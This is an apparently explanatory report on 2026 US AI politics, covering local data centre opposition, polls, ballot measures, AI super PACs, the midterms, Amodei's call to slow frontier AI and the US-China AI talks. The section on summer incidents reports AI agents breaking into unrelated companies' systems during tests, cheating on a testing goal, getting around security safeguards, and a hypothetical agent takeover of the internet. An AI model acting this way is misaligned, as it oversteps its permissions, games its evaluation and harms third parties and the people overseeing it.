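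Presidents of both parties have tried to speed up construction. In January 2025 Joe Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal land for AI data centres. Six months later President Trump replaced that order with one aimed at data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of power, about as much as 80,000 homes use. He told agencies to exempt more projects from long environmental reviews, process their permits faster, and consider offering loans, grants and tax incentives. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

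Supplying the electricity is harder. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for standard rules on connecting very large users to the high-voltage grid. His department has also used emergency powers to keep old power plants open past their planned closing dates. Levy reports that the administration wants to turn Cold War uranium enrichment plants into sites that combine data centres and power plants.

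All of this mainly speeds up federal decisions. Most data centres stand on private land, where local governments control zoning and states regulate water and much of the electricity supply, so Trump cannot make a county approve one. In August 2026 he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a big data centre, for the jobs and taxes, but conceded that the industry needed "a little public relations help".

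### How much opposition there is

In March 2026, 71% of adults said they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Opposition to nuclear power plants, which Gallup has asked about in similar words since 2001, was 53% in the same survey and has never passed 63%.

Other pollsters got very different results. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which supporters of a local data centre outnumbered opponents. Supporters also outnumbered opponents in a poll by Napolitan News (2026), which first explained what a data centre does. Climate Power (2026), an environmental advocacy group, found slightly more opponents than supporters. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports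 that CNBC found almost five opponents for every supporter in October.

| Poll on a data centre nearby | Support | Oppose | Opponents as a share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, reported in February 2026, in Draeger | 37% | 28% | 43% |
| Gallup, March | 27% | 71% | 72% |
| Napolitan News, May | 49% | 40% | 45% |
| Climate Power, June | 35% | 44% | 56% |
| CNBC, October, in Political Wire | 13% | 63% | 83% |

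Nearly all of Gallup's respondents took a side, but about a third of Politico's did not, so many people probably had no firm view early in the year. Opposition to a local data centre then rose 12 points in four months, to 61% in a survey that ended in July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that voters' support for building data centres across the country also fell, from 65% in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026.

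The Politico poll also asked people to imagine paying for a data centre through their energy bills. Support fell from 37% to 23% if the bill rose by $5 a month, and to 12% if it rose by $50. More than half of that drop came with the first $5, which suggests that many people object to paying anything for a technology company's data centre.

If so, companies could meet the objection cheaply. In a city of 100,000 households, $5 a month per household is $6 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of a large data centre. But residents would have to trust the company or the utility to keep its word. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, only 15% of voters thought a voluntary pledge by the industry was enough, while 61% wanted Congress to make it binding.

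### Bills, water, jobs and AI itself

Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about local life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share worried about costs, including higher bills. Most of the remaining objections were about AI.

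Electricity bills therefore seem to matter less when the pollster does not mention them. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard University's Salata Institute, likewise reports that many Americans care more about how a data centre might affect life in their community than how it might affect power bills.

Water and farmland matter most in dry, rural places. Clayton Tucker, whom Texans elected agriculture commissioner in November, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere were afraid for their dwindling water supplies (*AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026). Information may ease some of these fears. The Rainey Center found a net shift of 31 points towards support when it told voters that modern data centres recycle their water, though people accept such reassurance more easily from a pollster than from a developer.

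Jobs are the main argument for data centres. Gallup found that 55% of people who supported local construction mentioned jobs, and construction unions have sent members to council meetings to defend projects. But most of the work ends when construction does. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

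Some people oppose data centres because of AI. Buchanan's participants also wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance or let companies collect more personal information. Most Americans have expressed the same worry about AI itself. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, argued that broader anxiety about AI shaped how people saw data centres.

But dislike of AI cannot explain why opposition to data centres grew so fast. Annenberg's measure of local opposition rose by 12 points, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed at 39%. Change Research asked some voters a question that mentioned AI and others one that mentioned only storing and processing data. Opposition to building data centres nationwide was 55% with the first wording and 51% with the second. In the CNBC poll, about 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies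 to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home.

Opponents of data centres can still slow AI down without meaning to. If every county refuses one for good local reasons, the country may end up with too few, and a supporter of racing China could fairly say that nobody voted for that result. The Rainey Center asked voters about a similar choice. 48% wanted to prioritise local concerns about electricity and water even if companies built more data centres overseas, while 28% preferred to make building in the United States easier. The question did not mention China, and "overseas" could mean an ally, so the result does not show that voters would accept a Chinese lead.

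### From proposal to construction in New Mexico

The dispute over Project Jupiter, a data centre complex near the Mexican border, continued after local officials approved it. In September 2025 the commissioners of Doña Ana County voted 4–1 to let its developers use up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds. Under this arrangement the county exempts the project from property tax but lends no money, and the developers agreed to pay $360 million over 30 years in place of the tax. They also promised about 750 permanent jobs, or $220 million of investment per job if they spend the full $165 billion.

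Opponents worried about water and about pollution from the gas plants planned to power the site. The developers said their cooling system would reuse the same water. Days after the vote, OpenAI and Oracle named the county as a site for Stargate, their national programme of AI data centres.

The dispute then moved to the state government, where the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged permits for wells that would supply the site with millions of gallons of water. The group said the state had ignored its own rules on notifying the public. Levy quotes a Republican candidate for the county commission, a water rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family, who said farmers and ranchers were worried too. By August 2026, Oracle and OpenAI were nevertheless building the complex.

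Local officials elsewhere have rejected data centres, but a rejection may not end a project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer switched to air cooling, which needs less water but generally more electricity, and continued with its plans outside the city limits.

Counts of blocked projects are hard to interpret because they include delayed projects that may still go ahead. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 20 projects worth $98 billion that opponents blocked or delayed between April and June 2025. The University of Virginia puts the total stalled or blocked by public opposition at more than $100 billion. By comparison, five companies expected to spend seven times that total in 2026.

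### Moratoria and ballot measures

Opposition grew strong enough to change the policies of governors who had courted the industry. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the global centre for Google's AI data centres. In August 2026 he promised to end the state tax break for data centres, worth more than $1 billion a year, and before the election he made Texas the second state to pause their construction, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, had already ordered a one-year ban on large data centres.

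On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposed to development won 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal to require a review of data centres and other projects.

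More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while five other towns, including Piqua and Urbana, banned them altogether (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) report in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* that 77% of 265,967 votes on the measures favoured some restriction, though their outlet campaigns against the industry and counts 47 measures instead of 41. These votes were a tiny fraction of the national vote, and none was on whether AI companies should slow down. The measures also appeared mostly where opponents had already organised, so the results cannot show how the rest of the country would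 have voted.

### The AI industry's super PACs

AI companies, their executives and their investors tried to influence the elections mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

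| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national regulation, with preemption of state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself |
| Spent on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

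Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First but barred it from spending the money on elections. A company can still help a network by paying for its non-election work.

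Leading the Future also made some of its spending hard to follow. It sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about two-fifths of it on Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Bores was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district and lost in June to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could say that it had beaten a leading supporter of AI regulation, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation. Nor does it show that supporting regulation wins elections, since Bores lost despite having about twice as much super PAC money behind him as against him.

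After that the industry became more cautious. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and Graham lost the election.

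Backing safe candidates makes a super PAC look more successful than it is. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network, advertised a success rate of roughly 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Legislators may still be grateful for money they did not need, so the AI networks may have gained influence in Congress by backing safe candidates, even if they changed few results.

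#### What the advertisements said about China

When Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, it argued that laws like the RAISE Act would help China win the race for AI. Its attack advertisements instead criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement. His work there was more likely to anger Democrats in Manhattan than the argument about China. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, did use the racing argument, paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat.

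Candidates mostly talked about data centres. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that by August, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centres, split almost equally between the parties. Both parties made much the same case, that data centres get too many tax breaks, raise electricity bills and need stricter rules. By the end of October the total had reached $173 million, according to Otterbein and Thompson's *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (2026).

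Some Democrats also criticised their opponents for having the industry's support. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding those companies to account. One of the advertisements, in North Carolina, attacked a Republican for accepting help from an AI super PAC.

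Republicans spent about as much as Democrats on advertisements that mostly attacked data centres, even though their president defended data centres as essential to beating China. Campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so Republican consultants evidently did not expect voters to care more about national security than about their electricity bills.

### Did AI decide the elections?

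Democrats won control of both houses of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. They gained at least seven Senate seats, according to Friedman's *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (2026). Many of the winners had promised to restrict data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and took his seat.

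Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were "AI boosters" on its scorecard of votes and statements. The article does not say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If most were, the figure is little evidence that supporting AI contributed to the losses.

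The super PACs' results are also weak evidence that voters were punishing the AI industry. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, including those backed by Public First, which wanted stricter rules. Voters angry at the industry would have had no reason to punish Public First's candidates. Abbott and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had both turned against data centres as the election approached, but only Shapiro won.

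Surveys differ widely on how much data centres and AI mattered to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that more than half of voters in the exit polls called data centres a major factor in their vote. But Buchanan said that when his firm asked people after the election what had driven their votes, AI came last, at 1%. In an October NBC News poll, 3% considered AI data centres the country's most important issue.

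These figures are compatible because voters could call several issues a major factor but only one the most important, and most people chose something else. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters were most concerned about the economy and strongly preferred the Democrats on it. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their community and still voted mainly for Republicans.

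Data centres may have contributed to the anger about prices. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that voters' main worry about data centres was electricity costs, so people who named the cost of living as their top issue may have had data centres partly in mind. But the article also mentions that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Those Democrats may have been running in harder places, and the issue would have given them less of an advantage if their Republican opponents also attacked data centres.

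The elections are therefore much better evidence of what voters think about data centres than of what they think about the speed of AI development. Opponents of local data centres won almost everywhere that voters could decide on them directly, and their opposition made governors change course before anyone had voted. Some Democrats in Congress want to halt construction nationally, but Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, was wary of reading the local votes as a national mandate. Mamo said that parts of the country are looking for economic development and that banning America from building data centres would not be "a good idea".

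## The September 2026 call to slow down and President Trump's refusal

Seven weeks before the midterm elections, the heads of four leading AI companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, and President Trump rejected the idea the next day. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause, but no leading laboratory paused.

### The summer incidents

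In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI said the system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had found secret information it could use to cheat, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that models in training at OpenAI had also had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed this only after the break-in.

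The agents did little damage, but they alarmed people by attacking systems that had nothing to do with their task and that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI had lost control of its own test, though some researchers reasonably object to calling this "rogue" AI, since the software was pursuing a goal that people had set.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between 30 July and 9 September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, the company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*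 (2026) describe similar intrusions.

Pressure was also growing inside the companies. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). They wanted Washington to prepare for a slowdown but did not call for one. The same month, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry (Siegler, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026).

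### From Coxon's resignation to the essay

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the initial stage of training a model, and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly." Nine days later, the post had 172 million views (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). In a second post, Coxon claimed that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

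Trump dismissed fears of extinction on Thursday, before any company head had called for a slowdown. On Friday Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, also published an explanation, writing that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Supporters of racing China make a similar argument about countries.

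### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, both based on developments in the previous few months. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

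The other reason was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them as a network, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is weak evidence for the timing of this forecast, but better evidence for his more modest claim that companies were testing agents they could not reliably contain.

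The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs government help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
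3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training models but take longer to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. This slowdown is much milder than the pause called for in the 2023 letter. It applies to new capabilities, so hospitals and businesses could keep adopting existing models.

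Amodei had thought the 2023 proposal made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had models with real faults to examine. He believed an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

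#### How China limits the plan

Amodei accepted much of the racing argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, he argued, the Chinese companies would pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

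If American companies slow down alone, their lead over Chinese companies limits how much extra time they can gain before the Chinese catch up. Suppose the lead is seven months, which is Epoch AI's average, and the Americans work at half speed while the Chinese carry on as before. After 14 months the Americans have made seven months' progress and the Chinese 14, so the lead is gone and the next American models have been delayed by seven months. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts 28 months, but the delay is still seven months (28 − 21), spread over a longer period.

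Seven months is less than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. American companies could gain the remaining time only by increasing their lead or getting China to slow down too. In his essay, Amodei asked for help with both. Besides talks, he wanted Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

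Amodei's two requests may work against each other, since Beijing has less reason to cooperate with a government that is trying to hold it back. Anthropic had argued the opposite in a pair of scenarios for 2028, in which China is most likely to engage on safety if the United States has kept its lead in computing power. The history of arms control offers some support for each view. When the United States deployed new missiles in Europe, the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks for over a year, but it later returned and negotiated seriously.

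Bauschard argues that the essay contradicts itself, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when he turns to China, that governments will keep control of it. This criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei considered both outcomes. He wrote that Chinese projects would run the same alignment risks, and could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks".

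### What the other companies endorsed

Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. By that evening three competitors had replied on X. Berkowitz is the source for the times and most of the wording in the table, and ABC News is the source for Altman's commitment.

| Time | Who | Endorsement | Specific commitment reported that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX, which now includes xAI | "Dario is right." | None |
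| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." | Evaluators inside OpenAI |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The details need working through, but the direction is correct" | None |

All three endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan, but none said how much their own company would slow down. Altman accepted only the first step, which lets outsiders see how fast a company is moving but does not slow it down. Musk's agreement is weak evidence that he would slow down, because he also signed the 2023 letter and then launched xAI less than four months later.

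In an interview with *Fortune* released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This was a more costly sign of caution, since a company gives up money by delaying a share sale, though it may also have other reasons to wait.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed with Amodei, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026). A slowdown could hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

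Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have had no other way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Data centres were unpopular, and members of Congress were beginning to think that restricting AI would win votes. Public opinion may therefore have influenced the companies by making legislation more likely. But the public did not clearly favour a slowdown. A Politico poll that week found Americans split over slowing down at the risk of falling behind. The incidents and resignations explain the timing at least as well as public opinion does, and Amodei's stated reasons were technical.

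### Washington's replies

David Sacks replied late on Saturday night that the companies set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence, Superville and Tang report. If they did not slow down voluntarily, he added, people would know that the call was an attempt to get regulations that favoured the companies, or an election trick.

Sacks was right that no law required these companies to train their next models as fast as possible, but his answer conflicts with his argument about China. He held that the United States should not slow down alone because China would catch up. Each AI company has the same problem with its competitors, and an agreement between them to slow down could break antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver. Sacks could reply, without contradicting himself, that he wanted neither the country nor the companies to slow down and was only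 testing whether the companies meant what they said.

Trump answered reporters on Sunday 13 September, while watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg. Superville and Tang report that he allowed for guardrails but attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

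The last claim has some basis, since a leading country has more influence over international rules and more time to spend on safety. But it does not address the concern that set off the episode. The summer's intrusions happened at American companies, which were in the lead, and a larger lead would not have contained their agents.

Trump did accept some restraints on the industry. In June, according to Parekh, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. In August, according to Siegler, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before companies released them widely. The administration was willing to delay the release of finished models but did not want companies to develop new ones more slowly. Sixteen days after the remarks in Ireland, Trump and the companies signed a voluntary accord on safety.

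The congressional leaders disagreed more about speed than about rules. Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" that would preserve the country's edge over China. He proposed bringing industry leaders together for one big meeting and said there was no need to panic. Hakeem Jeffries wanted "decisive action now" to slow the pace of development, and noted that the companies' own leaders had acknowledged the need. He criticised Republicans for letting members go home for the rest of September.

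Neither leader said what Congress should do. Johnson's position is consistent only if guardrails cause little delay, which might be true of safety testing. Jeffries did not explain how far the United States could slow before China caught up. But the company heads had made his position easier to defend, because opponents could no longer say that only people who did not understand the technology wanted to slow it down.

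Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). That is true of Anthropic, and it fits poorly with the older claim that hostile officials impose regulation on the industry. The companies could reply that they were begging because none of them could safely slow down first.

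### Has Anthropic been consistent?

Amodei had changed his mind within the year. *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he considered slowing AI basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In February, Anthropic dropped the commitments in its 2023 safety policy to pause training unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

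Dropping that promise and calling for a slowdown seven months later can be consistent. Someone may think that a company that slows down alone only hands the lead to a rival, but that safety research would have time to catch up if every company slowed down. The January view covered democracies acting together, so it is harder to reconcile with September's. Amodei's explanation is that AI began improving itself faster and that the Hugging Face incident showed what could go wrong. Those are reasonable grounds for changing one's mind, but a company that withdraws one promise when it becomes inconvenient gives outsiders less reason to rely on its next one.

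On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

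The signatures are better evidence that the signers distrust Anthropic than that they support a slowdown, since some of them want AI to develop faster. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, a competitor. Neither fact refutes the accusation, which is based on what Anthropic had said and done.

Amodei replied in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that a careful leading company can improve the rest of the industry. When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he argued, those companies become more interested in it. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its principles, and that it would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. One such sacrifice, the February 2026 refusal that led Trump to order federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's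 AI, is easy to confirm.

Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this harm outweighs the benefit, because others copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, which he considers inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can set an example without being first, though less powerfully. The dispute depends on how much extra influence Anthropic gains from its lead compared with how much that lead speeds up everyone else, and nobody has measured either.

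#### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought he put commercial ambition first because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November and raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, objected mainly to letting the industry design its own supervision. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He asked who would pay the evaluators at a company where, by his account, even entry-level jobs advertise salaries of around $400,000. He argued that if Anthropic paid them as well as its own staff, they would depend on it,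 and if it paid them much less, many would soon apply to work there. He compared the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's misleading books before it collapsed in 2001.

Karpf goes too far in claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to make other companies accept evaluators, and in November he called for mandatory testing by agencies or organisations they license. But until such a law passes, Karpf's criticism applies. Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

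In early November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. The finding was awkward for a company calling for slower progress, but it may have pleased investors who were about to buy Anthropic's shares.

#### The "gift to China" objection

Some critics thought Amodei was too soft on China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published on 16 September, Leavy (2026) praised Trump for repeating that whoever wins AI wins. Others thought Amodei was too aggressive. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War after he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Both criticisms could be right, since a policy can slow American companies while antagonising Beijing.

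In principle, Amodei's limit answers the objection that he was helping China, because American companies would never slow down by more than their lead. But the size of the lead is uncertain, and companies that slowed down by seven months, the estimated lead, would fall behind if the true lead were four. A cautious plan would therefore have to stop well short of the limit, leaving even less time for safety research.

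The objection also assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down in return. Coxon hoped they would reach the same conclusions about the danger as their American colleagues, but a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu gives that hope only limited support. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates Liu's prediction that AI would probably match him at his speciality within six months to a year. He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, but he saw no point in holding back, because other companies would develop their models anyway: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI, and wanted frontier AI to be open and cheap. Liu is one engineer and does not speak for his company or his government, but his reasoning is almost the same as that of the American researchers Benton described.

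### Has any company slowed down?

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed training, but there was no measurement showing that either was making slower progress.

OpenAI acted first, delaying the training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI was responding to a specific failure, and a careful company might have done the same without any agreement on pacing.

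On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress was too slow. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

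Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, losing six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of the lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model to estimate that the effect would be to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

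The estimates differ because research continues while a training run is delayed. A company's staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods, so the delayed run may produce a better model. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect because it would apply to each new model. He predicts that if Anthropic kept it up throughout AI's increasing acceleration of its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are the medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that Anthropic continues what it has so far called an experiment.

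Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, as RogerDearnaley pointed out in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). This could matter more because it could slow progress for as long as they stay there, while a delayed run ends in January.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled comes closest to a direct measurement, because METR's researchers reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed staff. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks and that the researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The estimate supports Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up its own development. METR published it before Anthropic announced the delay, so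 it cannot show whether the delay had any effect.

A gap between new models would not prove that the September call had worked either, because Siegler had already noticed an apparent lull at the frontier in August, weeks before the essay. Investors did not treat Anthropic's delay as a serious loss. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a single day's trading can have many causes. Lotz mentions no comparable delay at Google or SpaceX, whose leaders had also endorsed Amodei's call.

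## The White House accord, talks with Beijing and bills in Congress

In the last week of September 2026, President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI, and six American companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Trump had refused a slowdown earlier that month, and neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Some members of Congress and Dario Amodei of Anthropic want laws that would set such limits.

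### The September summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both points from a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports them from the Chinese side.

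A quick message through the channel could keep an incident like the summer's break-ins from escalating. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and got into a Chinese electricity company's computers, Chinese officials could easily mistake this for an attack by the US government, and might retaliate before anyone in Washington knew what had happened.

But neither government has explained which incidents are serious enough to report or what each side must tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both have reasons to keep quiet about an accident that reveals a weakness or a secret ability. A channel also doesn't help if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when the American defence secretary called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

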